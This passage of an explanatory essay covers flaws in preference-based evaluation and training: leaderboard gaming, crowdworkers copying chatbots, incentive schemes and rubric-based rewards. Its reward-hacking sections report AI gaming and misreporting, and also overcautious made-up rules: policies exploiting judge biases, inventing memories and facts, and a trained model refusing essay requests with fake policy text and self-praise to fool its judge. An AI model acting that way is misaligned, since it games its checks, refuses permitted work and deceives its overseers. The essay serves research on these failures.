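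The two sides disagreed about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent figures for its simulated gain: about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from twenty in another. Arena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. Arena's own simulation of 50 identical variants, with 3,000 votes each, produced a gain of about 11 points, which shrinks as new votes arrive. The estimate of 15 points for 27 variants is much closer to Arena's figure than to 100.

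Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, also distinguishes luck from real differences between variants, and argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the standard error is 7.5, the observed scores have a standard deviation of √(10² + 7.5²) = 12.5, and the best of 27 should score about 25 points above the average. About 16 of those points are real, and the other 9 are luck that new votes would remove.

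This is a good answer to the statistical complaint, but those 16 points only measure how well the variant does in Arena votes. If the variants' answers differ in length or enthusiasm as well as accuracy, the developer may be choosing the variant that benefits most from voters' biases. The operators also stressed that they publish a score only for the model a company releases. Willison, a software developer and blogger, replied that this missed the point, because a company could still test dozens of models and keep all the lower scores secret.

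### False votes and later changes

People can also vote dishonestly. Someone who wants to promote a model must first recognise it, since Arena hides the names until after the vote. The simplest way is to ask the model who made it, but a distinctive style may also identify it. The voter can then choose that model every time, or have a program do so from many accounts.

A small number of false votes can change a close ranking. If a model has won 9,000 of 18,000 votes against equally strong opponents, 200 false wins would raise its score by about four points, twice the gap between seventh and tenth place in November 2026. But an attacker would need about 6,000 conversations to meet the model 200 times if it appeared in 3.3 per cent of contests, the lowest peak rate that Singh and colleagues measured for any developer, and faking a lead of fifty points would be far harder.

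LMArena's May 2025 policy included limits on votes per internet address and checks for automated traffic. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site also discards conversations in which users try to identify a model; these account for less than 4 per cent of votes. In September 2025 it began removing votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns. This can catch people who click arbitrarily or always support one company, but a careful attacker could try to avoid detection by mixing false votes with honest ones.

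Arena has continued to find biases in honest votes. In 2026 it started turning some ordinary chats into contests partway through. Voters in these contests favoured the reply on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term to its regression for each bias, as it had done for style.

The rules on private testing have changed less. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several unreleased variants and see the results privately. If a developer then releases one of them, its score is "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. The new votes correct for a variant being chosen because of a lucky score, but readers still don't learn how many variants were tested and not released.

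Arena now also ranks models by what happens while they work. Since June 2026, its Agent Arena has tracked signals such as whether users download the files a model produces and how often they have to correct it. In October it added an index of failures such as unauthorised actions and false reports that a task is finished. A download is better evidence that a file is useful than a compliment is, although people also download files that turn out to be useless.

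### When a ranking becomes a reward

A biased vote does less damage in a ranking than in training. Someone who trusts the ranking too much may choose a slightly worse assistant, but the vote doesn't change the assistant itself. The operators can also correct the ranking later, because they still have the votes. LMSYS corrected for answer length by running a new regression on past contests. OpenAI couldn't do this with GPT-4o, because users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped set the model's billions of parameters and nobody could subtract their influence. The company went back to an older model instead.

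This difference disappears when developers use the ranking to decide what to build. Using votes to choose the best of 27 variants is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models instead of replies, and like any optimisation it can favour the judges' mistakes. It is a weak form of training because the developer makes only one choice, but companies can repeat it with every release.

Companies can also train on the site's data directly. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from Arena. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena requests, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. The extra data brought little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that a language model judges the answers on ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show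 that human voters would have seen as much improvement.

According to *From Lists to Emojis*, a reward model can learn to score a format such as lists or bold text significantly higher when less than 1 per cent of its training data is biased towards that format. A developer who mixes Arena votes into a much larger dataset therefore can't assume that the other data will outweigh the voters' tastes.

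## Paid labellers who cheat

Paid labellers usually earn money for finishing tasks, and they can finish a comparison most quickly by picking an answer without reading either one. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote without pay, so most of them have little reason to fake a preference.

In June 2025 Inc Magazine published Blum's *Internal docs*, a report on Scale AI, which hires contractors to write and label training data for AI companies. Its "Bulba Experts" programme was meant to have specialists help train Google's AI systems. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the programme with what Scale AI's documents called spam: "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes".

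In *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, Landymore summarises what former contractors told a magazine. The work often called for an advanced degree, but nobody verified that contributors had one. A former manager who approved submissions said there were "no background checks whatsoever" and that the company had once assigned 800 spammers to the manager's team. Many spammers got paid. Some returned after the company removed them, using a VPN to hide their location. Memos called for excluding all contributors from certain countries, including Kenya and Pakistan.

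A Scale AI spokesperson replied that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had safeguards "to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". Both accounts could be partly true, because the contractors were describing the work Scale received, not what it sent to customers. It is not publicly known how much spam reached Google or whether it made any model worse.

Removing suspected cheats also leads to mistakes. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, spreadsheets that Scale AI had left open to anyone with the link marked some contractors as "cheating" and others as "mistakenly banned".

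### How many workers use chatbots

Fluent chatbot answers are harder to recognise than gibberish. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gave the first estimate of how often workers submit them. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, were asked to summarise medical abstracts. The researchers used keystroke records and a program that recognised machine-written text to estimate that workers had used a language model for 33 to 46 per cent of the summaries. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) put the share at about 30 per cent for a similar task. Asking workers not to use chatbots and making it harder to copy text cut this share by about half.

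The newest figures vary widely by recruitment platform. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They flagged participants who copied the questions and pasted in outside text, pasted text for every open question, or admitted using a chatbot. They flagged 8 per cent of participants on Prolific, a platform popular with academic researchers, and 83.7 per cent on Mechanical Turk. Each group had only about 50 people, but *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports a similar figure for Prolific, about 9 per cent of 928 participants, despite measures to deter cheating.

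A study from April 2026 seems to contradict these numbers. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the study flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and 16 per cent of 400 from Mechanical Turk. But the study was mainly about programs that fill in a survey by themselves, so it may have missed people who pasted in a few answers. Prolific funded the study and supplied the detector, which outside researchers have not been able to test.

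All of these figures are for written answers, mostly in surveys, so they are weak evidence of how often labellers let a chatbot choose the better of two replies. That choice is a single click, which leaves no pasted text to count. But companies that train models clearly have the problem too. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. One said people use AI "all the time" and lose their jobs for it all the time. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

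### Why copied answers are hard to detect

An internal document that Cox obtained forbids reviewers on these projects to use AI detection tools, because the tools "are not reliable". Instead, reviewers look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI and suspiciously fast work. The document also forbids reviewers to tell workers how they were caught, since that would make AI use easier to hide next time.

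Speed may be a poor clue to cheating. In Xu and Malkin's survey, the suspected chatbot users took a median of about ten minutes and everyone else about six, although the difference could be due to chance. Wording was more revealing. When asked for the shape of a red ball, 80 per cent of the suspected users answered with some form of "sphere", while most of the others wrote "round" or "circle". But a cheat who knows about this question can easily avoid that answer. NORC, an American research organisation, also warns in a review that real respondents who make little effort can trigger the same warning signs as fraud.

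With preference labels, reviewers have even less evidence to work with. *Who's Your Judge?* (2025) introduces a detector that uses only the scores and the text being judged. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) proposes a statistical test of whether a language model can join a group of human annotators without standing out. A developer could instead monitor labellers while they work, but they may object. *Why should Big Tech know what you're working on?* (Euronews, October 2026) reported an accusation that Scale AI was spying on its trainers.

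### Test questions with known answers

An older defence checks only whether a worker's answers are right, not how the worker arrived at them. The developer hides some questions with known answers among the ordinary work and rejects the work of anyone who gets too many of them wrong.

Suppose honest workers get 90 per cent of test questions right, while people who click at random get half. If a batch contains ten of these questions and the pass mark is eight, an honest worker passes 93 per cent of the time and a random clicker 5 per cent. But someone who copies from a chatbot that is right 90 per cent of the time passes as often as the honest worker.

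Some chatbot users fail test questions that chatbots can answer. Xu and Malkin asked participants a simple multiple-choice question about a paragraph they had just read. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered it correctly, but only 67.4 per cent of the suspected chatbot users did, compared with 90.9 per cent of the other participants. The researchers suspect that the first group used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the rest without reading. By contrast, the people flagged in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* did better than the other participants, by up to 1.5 standard deviations. Test questions therefore catch careless workers, including careless chatbot users, but not those who use a chatbot for every answer.

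The developer also needs questions with indisputable answers. For condolence letters, these would be pairs in which one letter gets the dead man's name wrong, but a labeller can spot that error without reading closely enough to judge the tone. The crowdworkers in Hosking's study almost always passed an attention check but still missed most of the factual errors.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

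If several people label each item, a developer can estimate how reliable they are without knowing any of the answers. The standard method comes from Dawid and Skene, who published it in 1979. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, describe how it works. Each worker has a table of error rates, which gives the probability of each label for each true answer. The method estimates these tables and the true answers together:

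1. Guess the true answer to every question, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each worker's labels with these guesses to estimate that worker's error rates.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate how likely each answer is, so that reliable workers count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Suppose the method has estimated that Ann is right 90 per cent of the time and that two other workers are right 60 per cent of the time. Ann says A, the others say B, and both answers are equally common overall. The odds in favour of A are

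(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 4

so A is right with a probability of 80 per cent, although the majority chose B.

The method can learn even from labellers who deliberately choose badly. One contractor told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst response. If the method estimates that a labeller picks the worse reply 80 per cent of the time, it treats their vote for A as four-to-one evidence for B. It gives random votes no weight because they carry no information.

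The method depends on workers making their mistakes independently. Suppose five people label each comparison, and three of them copy the same chatbot, which is right 70 per cent of the time. The other two are honest and right 80 per cent of the time. The copiers always form the majority, so the first guess is always the chatbot's answer, and the copiers appear to be right 100 per cent of the time. The honest workers appear to be right only when they agree with the chatbot. This happens when both are right or both are wrong, in 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62 per cent of cases. Repeating the steps doesn't help, because the method now treats the copiers as always right.

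Zhang and colleagues tested this on 10,461 comparisons of chatbot replies, each labelled by two ordinary workers and two experts. They replaced some of the workers with simulated cheats. Up to a fifth copied GPT-4, up to a fifth answered at random, and up to a fifth mostly gave the most common label. They then measured how often each method gave a real worker a higher score than a cheat, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Dawid and Skene's method averaged only 0.68. In the worst tenth of the trials it got 0.41 or less, so it gave the cheat the higher score more often than not. It often did better than the researchers' own method when none of the cheats used a chatbot.

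If most workers share a bias, the method treats it as the truth, as a majority vote does, even when nobody cheats. It also can't distinguish a careless worker from a careful one with unusual taste, since both often disagree with the rest.

### Paying for honesty when nobody knows the truth

A developer can try to make honest work pay better than dishonest work, instead of looking for dishonest workers afterwards. A simple bonus for agreeing with other workers rewards dishonesty in anyone with an unusual opinion, who would earn more by guessing what the others will say.

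Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, avoids this by asking two questions: what you think, and how many other people you expect to give each answer. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than the group predicted. The main part of the score is

log(actual share / predicted share)

Suppose 30 per cent of readers say they would welcome a joke in a condolence letter, and the group had predicted 20 per cent. A reader who answers "yes" scores log(0.3 / 0.2) = 0.41, while one who answers "no" scores log(0.7 / 0.8) = −0.13, although "no" is much more common. Readers can expect to score higher by answering honestly because people treat their own opinion as evidence about everybody else's. Someone who likes the joke tends to expect a higher share of "yes" answers than the others do, so she expects the group to underestimate how common her answer is. The proof assumes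 that people start from the same beliefs and draw the right conclusions from their own opinions. Asking for predictions also adds work to every label.

Peer prediction does without the extra question. It pays a worker according to how well her answers predict those of a colleague. According to Zhang and colleagues, the original version from 2005 required the developer to know in advance how the workers' answers were related. Dasgupta and Ghosh removed this requirement in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013) by having each worker do several tasks. A simple version of their idea pays

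(agreement on the same task) − (agreement on unrelated tasks)

The subtraction removes any agreement unrelated to the task. If labels A and B are each right half of the time and honest workers are right 80 per cent of the time, two workers labelling the same letter agree with a probability of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two workers labelling different letters agree half of the time by chance. The table compares honest work with other behaviour. The chatbot in it is right 70 per cent of the time, chooses each label equally often and always gives the same answer to the same question.

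| The two workers | Same task | Unrelated tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Both always say A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Both click at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| One honest, one copies the chatbot | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Both copy the chatbot | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Always saying A earns nothing, so the lazy strategy that ruins a simple agreement bonus no longer works. But a worker who copies the chatbot when everybody else is honest still earns 0.12, compared with 0.18 for honesty, and may decide that the saved effort is worth the difference. If a share q of the other workers copy the chatbot, honesty earns 0.18 − 0.06q on average and copying earns 0.12 + 0.38q. Once q is above about 14 per cent, copying pays better even for someone who doesn't mind the work, so payments meant to reward honesty would encourage the remaining honest workers to cheat.

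Zhang and colleagues propose that the developer should also label the questions with a chatbot, and compare only questions to which it gave the same answer. Two workers who copy that chatbot both say A on every question it labelled A, so they always agree, on shared and unrelated tasks, and score 1 − 1 = 0. Two honest workers still agree on 68 per cent of the shared tasks but on only about 53 per cent of the unrelated ones, so they score 0.15. The payment now rewards only knowledge that the developer could not have got from the chatbot.

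In the test with simulated cheats, this method averaged 0.85, compared with 0.68 for Dawid and Skene's, and scored above 0.77 in nine out of ten trials. But some real workers scored below the average cheat, perhaps because they had difficult questions or were also cheating. The method works best if the developer uses the same model as the cheats. With a different model, copied labels often matched honest ones more closely than chance would explain, so cheats could still earn money. The mathematical guarantee for such imperfect cases covers people who either do a task or skip it, not those who form an opinion and then adjust it to match a chatbot's answer.

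The strongest model in these tests was GPT-4, which is now old. As chatbots get better at predicting what honest people would choose, honest labellers' answers add less that can be rewarded. A developer could then save money by asking the chatbot directly, unless the purpose is to find out what people think.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies the same idea to the models themselves. A model earns reward if its answer helps a judge predict another model's answer. If reading the first answer raises the judge's probability for the second from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward is log(0.4 / 0.2) = 0.69. Models that share a mistake could presumably earn rewards for it, as workers do when they copy the same chatbot.

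### Labellers who want to steer the model

Some labellers may work hard and still misreport, because they care what the model will do. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two labellers, adapted here to a choice between two condolence letters. Ann cares only about warmth and Ben only about brevity. Letter A scores 0.5 for both warmth and brevity, while Letter B scores 0.75 for warmth and 0 for brevity. The developer wants the letter with the higher total value to the two labellers.

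| | Letter A | Letter B |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's true value | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Ben's true value | 0.50 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Value Ann reports | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after Ann's misreport | 0.50 | 0.75 |

If both are honest, the developer picks letter A. But Ann can pretend to dislike brevity as much as she likes warmth by choosing long letters over short ones in her comparisons. The developer then picks letter B, so Ann gains 0.25 and Ben loses 0.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues also construct cases where a single labeller makes the result almost arbitrarily bad by claiming a strong preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

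A method is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k labellers, any strategyproof method can do k times worse than the best policy in the worst case. The proof builds on a 1970s theorem that, in elections with at least three possible winners, the only deterministic voting rule that never rewards lying is to let one fixed voter decide. Suppose ten labellers each value a different favourite at 1, the same second choice at almost 1, and everything else at 0. A method that always follows one labeller gives a total value of 1, while the shared second choice would give almost 10.

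This is a worst case, and the loss is smaller if the problem is simpler. If a model can adjust warmth, brevity and every other feature separately, the developer can estimate how much each labeller cares about each feature and use the median. Suppose three people give warmth weights of 1, 2 and 9. If the third person exaggerates and reports 900, the average jumps from 4 to 301, but the median stays at 2. The method is only approximately strategyproof because the developer has to estimate the weights from a limited number of comparisons. The most anyone can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so four times as many comparisons halve it.

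Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, analyse two other strategyproof rules. One holds a separate vote on each choice the model will face and counts only which option each person prefers, not how strongly, so exaggerating has no effect. The other picks a labeller at random and follows that person's preferences. Lying can't help the labellers, because a report matters only if its author is picked, and then an honest report gets that person the best result. With Ann and Ben, this rule would choose each letter half the time, for an average total of 0.875. That is less than the 1.00 they would get if both were honest and the developer maximised the total, but more than the 0.75 that results from Ann's lie.

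These results assume that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features, which is a considerable simplification for something like the tone of a letter. They also do not show how often labellers behave this way. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as strategic "once they understand the aggregation rule", but a contractor who compares replies for an hourly wage may not know how the developer will use the answers. People with a stake in a product have a clearer motive, as with false votes on Chatbot Arena. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) considers workers who compete for influence or payment over many rounds of training. Any system that learns from strangers is also at risk of poisoning, in which somebody submits false feedback to damage the model.

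The contractor who told Cox about choosing the worst responses was not sure it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too. That is reasonable if the others rate honestly and independently, but less so if many of them are copying the same chatbot.

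## Training models to write good prose

Even with honest labellers, a developer who wants a model to write well must decide what to reward. StepFun's *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes using checkers for tasks that have them and a preference model for the rest, much as DeepSeek did for R1. For prose, developers have tried having a language model apply written criteria, training judges on preferences, and learning rewards from expert writers' work.

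### How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with a new list for each request. An LLM judge, a language model that scores outputs, decides whether each criterion holds. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the verdicts like this:

R = (Σ₊ wₖgₖ + Σ₋ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ)) / Σ |wₖ|

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the judge finds that it holds and 0 if not. The first sum covers desirable features. The second covers undesirable ones, which have negative weights and earn points when they are absent. Take a letter of condolence:

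| Criterion | Weight | Does it hold? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the dead man | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Recalls a specific memory of him | 5 | No | 0 |
| Offers practical help | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Contains a platitude | −2 | No | 2 |

The reward is 7/12, or 0.58. If the model adds that he was "a wonderful man" and the judge wrongly counts this as a specific memory, the reward rises to 1. The reward also rises to 1 if the model invents a fishing trip, which the judge correctly counts as a specific memory. A better judge would fix the first problem but not the second, because the rubric doesn't require the memory to be true.

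Rubrics do have advantages. A developer can see which criteria a letter failed and change the weights. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a judge with a checklist was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard test but trained better policies. How the rubrics are written also matters. In another study they cite, models trained on rubrics written with a reference answer scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, while models trained on rubrics written without one scored 32.0.

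### When the judge misapplies the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained copies of a small Qwen model to answer medical and scientific questions. GPT-4o-mini judged some copies, and GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but much more expensive to run, judged the others. A panel of three stronger models from different companies then applied the same rubrics. The researchers counted how often all three panel members rejected criteria that the judge had only just begun to credit.

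| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Medical criteria wrongly credited before training | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| New medical credits that the panel rejected | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New science credits that the panel rejected | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the reward kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off. After step 200, the medical model trained with the weak judge lost a quarter of its gain on HealthBench, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended.

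In about a third of the errors, the answer met only some parts of a criterion. In another third, the judge gave credit for something the answer had only implied. In the rest, it accepted a related but different claim or an answer that only matched the general topic. The strong judge made about a seventh as many errors, of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions.

A policy doesn't learn to exploit every weakness in its judge. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gupta and Joshi deliberately planted eight biases in a judge. Policies learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two. Biases that had less to do with the task took longer to exploit.

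### When the rubric leaves something out

Mahmoud and colleagues also had the panel compare the medical model before and after it was trained with the strong judge. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without them, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent.

The panel's ratings on a seven-point scale suggest why. Training had made the answers more complete (+1.07) but less concise (−2.91), less relevant (−1.10) and less accurate (−0.85). About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 per cent to being correct or leaving something out. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead or bore its reader. The model learned to write longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were false.

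Language models also gave the rubric-free verdicts, so these are not ground truth, and questions about conciseness may have made the panel stricter about length than a patient would be. Each configuration was trained only once. But the loss of accuracy is hard to dismiss as a matter of taste, and the same pattern appeared in science and with the weak judge.

### A judge that was fooled by refusals

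Developers can train a judge on example verdicts instead of listing criteria. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a design like the one Gao and colleagues had used to study over-optimisation. GPT-OSS-120B was the "gold-standard" judge and scored replies from 0 to 9. Smaller models learned to predict its scores and then judged the policies being trained. Some gave a score immediately, while others had learned from the gold judge's reasoning and reasoned before scoring.

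Policies trained with the judges that did not reason failed in the familiar way, earning close to the maximum reward while their scores from the gold judge fell. Larger judges only delayed the decline. Giving a judge rubrics written by the gold judge raised its agreement with the gold judge from 87.8 to 89.7 (100 would be perfect) but didn't prevent the decline.

When trained with reasoning judges, a Llama model with eight billion parameters learned to refuse requests, even though the gold judge's scores made the training look successful. The scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply, and the researchers discovered the refusals when they read the model's outputs. Asked for a 350-word essay on which habits to change to become successful, the model replied that platform policy did not allow it to write essays. It then added a line marking the end of the response, a note praising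 the refusal, and an invented policy that banned exactly this request. The gold judge's instructions already included warnings against such tricks, and more specific warnings did not help.

The trick also earned high scores from a judge that was not used in training. In the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compares each reply with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Llama model won 89.6 per cent of these comparisons, more than DeepSeek-R1 (89.2) or Gemini 2.5 (85.2) and slightly less than OpenAI's o3 (92.4).

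Policies built on two Qwen models did not do as well on this test, and newer judges may be harder to fool. Still, a person would have noticed the missing essay at once, so the result shows that a second language model is a poor check on the first. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the verdicts of nine frontier judges were worth only about two independent votes.

### A reward learned from expert writing

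The gold judge was itself a language model. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, an October 2026 paper from Meta, Li, Jin and colleagues argue that language models' preferences are a bad standard for prose because the models undervalue expert writing. They removed one section, such as the introduction, from each of a set of good computer science papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 write replacements of about the same length. The same two models then judged the two versions. When asked only which was better, they chose the model-written version over the original in 63.5 to 84.6 per cent of cases. With rubrics that GPT-5.6 had helped to design, the model-written version won every time.

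Those rubrics listed the claims and results that a section should mention, so they rewarded sections that repeated material from the whole paper, which Li and colleagues call "mini-papers". They also penalized the human authors for details they had deliberately left out.

To correct this, the researchers assume that the expert's text deserves the higher score and search for rubrics that give it one. They don't write the rubrics themselves. They improve a meta-prompt, the instruction that tells a language model how to write a rubric for a given paper:

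1. A model writes a rubric for each paper from the current meta-prompt, without seeing the missing section.
2. A judge scores the human section and a model's section with that rubric.
3. Another model sees the average gap and the cases where the human lost, and revises the meta-prompt to widen the gap. Its instructions ask for "genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells".
4. After several rounds, the researchers keep the best version.

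A first trial used only 13 papers. On the five papers held back for validation, the average score for human writing rose from 3.4 to 5.0, while the average for the model's writing fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The learned rubrics rewarded concision, careful selection and keeping to the section's purpose.

Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B against such rubrics, which they call expert-aligned. For papers, they learned new rubrics against the improved model and trained it again. They also trained separate versions to continue stories and to write sections of Wikipedia articles. For these, the experts were writers of older fiction, including Pulitzer and Nobel prize winners, and editors of highly rated articles. GPT-5.6, which was not the judge during training, scored the results on a scale where the human original gets 10.

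| Task | Before training | After training | Best other model | Blind choices for the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper sections | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 16 of 18 |
| Stories | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 (Claude Opus 5) | 19 of 20 |
| Wikipedia sections | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 (GPT-5.6) | Not reported |

The last column is the best evidence that the writing improved, because it records people's choices. The researchers made these choices themselves, and the paper sections they judged were written for their own papers. They criticised the untrained model's stories for similes such as "the air hung over the table like a warm cloth". They compared the trained model only with its untrained version, not with human authors or stronger models. The claim that the trained model writes better than Claude is based on the kind of rubrics it was trained to satisfy.

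### Where the learned reward breaks down

The method needs a judge that can recognise the qualities in the rubric. When Qwen3.5-27B itself was the judge, it ranked the model's writing above the human's on stories and Wikipedia articles, even with the learned rubrics. Li and colleagues attribute the small gain on Wikipedia articles partly to the larger Qwen model that judged during training. The Wikipedia task may also depend more on knowledge than on style, since the writer receives only a title and a heading.

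Policies can over-optimise learned rubrics too. After one round of training on papers, the model scored 11.0 on the first set of rubrics, higher than the human originals. But its score on the second set, which was designed to expose its remaining faults, had fallen from 10.4 to 7.0. Training on both sets brought that score back to 10.4. The researchers therefore report each model's lowest score on three sets of rubrics. Even on the second set, eight of the ten models tested scored higher than the human authors, so rubrics that expose one model's faults do not necessarily identify expert prose in general.

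The rubrics did not capture some changes in style. Training lengthened the average sentence in the stories from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the human text. The model also went from using too few semicolons to using too many. Li and colleagues added a few lines of code that compare such features with the human text and lower the reward when they differ. The average sentence fell to 20 words while the rubric score stayed at 8.2, so the large change in style had apparently not affected the judge's scores.

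A more basic objection is that the human text may not be better than the models'. If it isn't, the search will find rubrics that reward whatever distinguishes people from models. Li and colleagues offer some evidence against this. Under the learned rubrics, human authors beat GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points on papers judged high quality, 0.95 on medium ones and 0.37 on weak ones. If the rubrics only detected human authorship, the gap should have varied little with the quality of the paper. But no independent readers compared the human and model sections, so the claim that ordinary judges undervalue expert prose still depends partly on the authors' prestige.

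### Lay readers and trained writers

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) made that comparison for literary prose. Readers saw pairs of excerpts, one by a person and one by AI, without knowing which was which. The human writers had an MFA, a graduate degree in creative writing. Some of the readers also had this training, and the rest were college-educated general readers. For each pair, they chose which excerpt better matched a particular author's style and which was better written. The table shows how often they chose the AI excerpt. The figures for prompted models are calculated from the study's odds ratios.

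| AI text and question | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted model, style | 29% | 51% |
| Prompted model, quality | 27% | 57% |
| Model fine-tuned on the author's books, style | 74% | 80% |
| Model fine-tuned on the author's books, quality | 58% | 70% |

Trained writers and ordinary crowdworkers disagreed about the quality of the prompted models' prose. With these figures, a mixed pool of raters would prefer the AI's text on average unless trained writers made up at least about a quarter of the pool. A developer who recruited only ordinary crowdworkers would therefore train the model towards prose that trained writers reject.

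This would not obviously be wrong, because for entertainment the intended audience seems to be the better judge. Most readers have no degree in writing, and they know better than anyone else whether they enjoyed a page. The study's lay readers also preferred the AI's text consistently enough that the study does not attribute the preference to noise.

Someone who reads one excerpt can't tell that the same simile appears in everything the model writes. Trained writers may recognise a habit that other readers would find tiresome only after the twentieth story. Such habits matter more in an assistant with millions of users than in a single novelist. Trained writers' judgement should also carry more weight when readers can't easily tell how a text has affected them, for example when a clear but misleading explanation leaves them feeling well informed. For a condolence letter, the recipient's reaction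 matters more than the opinion of trained writers or other readers.

The second half of the table weakens the case for choosing sides. After the models learned to imitate an author's books, both groups preferred the models' text. This supports Li and colleagues' idea that good examples are a better guide than a language model's taste. It also undermines their assumption that the human text should always be preferred, at least for models this good at imitation.

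### Getting experts to agree

Experts are a useful standard only if they agree to some extent. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied how to raise agreement on proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers took part, four per question. They scored the proposals alone, from 1 to 5, and recorded their confidence. Then they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

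Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, so partners could not raise the agreement rate just by persuading each other. Guessing would produce about 50 per cent agreement.

| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not raise agreement overall. It helped only when combined with the confidence filter, perhaps because people who were still confident after hearing an objection had better reasons. The 68 per cent figure is based on only 65 comparisons.

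The researchers then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and let no proposal appear in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, including many that compare answers to different questions. The estimated agreement on these pairs is 77 per cent.

The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' choices 60 per cent of the time, and the others were close to chance. Some models changed their preferences when the two proposals swapped places. They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, even though the experts' rubric, which was in their instructions, discouraged this. When the two proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 matched the experts 69 per cent of the time.

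Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the order of the models is uncertain. But there is little sign that strength on the general tests carried over to this kind of judgement.

The filters that raised the experts' agreement also removed most of the difficult cases. After discussion, 65 of the 353 comparisons between answers to the same question came from a confident researcher, and fewer than 20 of those also had a two-point gap. Recordings of the discussions show why the experts had disagreed. In 17 per cent of cases somebody had misread the proposal, and in 9 per cent somebody did not know of earlier work. A conversation can correct such mistakes, but in 23 per cent of cases the experts had different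 expectations about what would work, and in 21 per cent they gave different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility.

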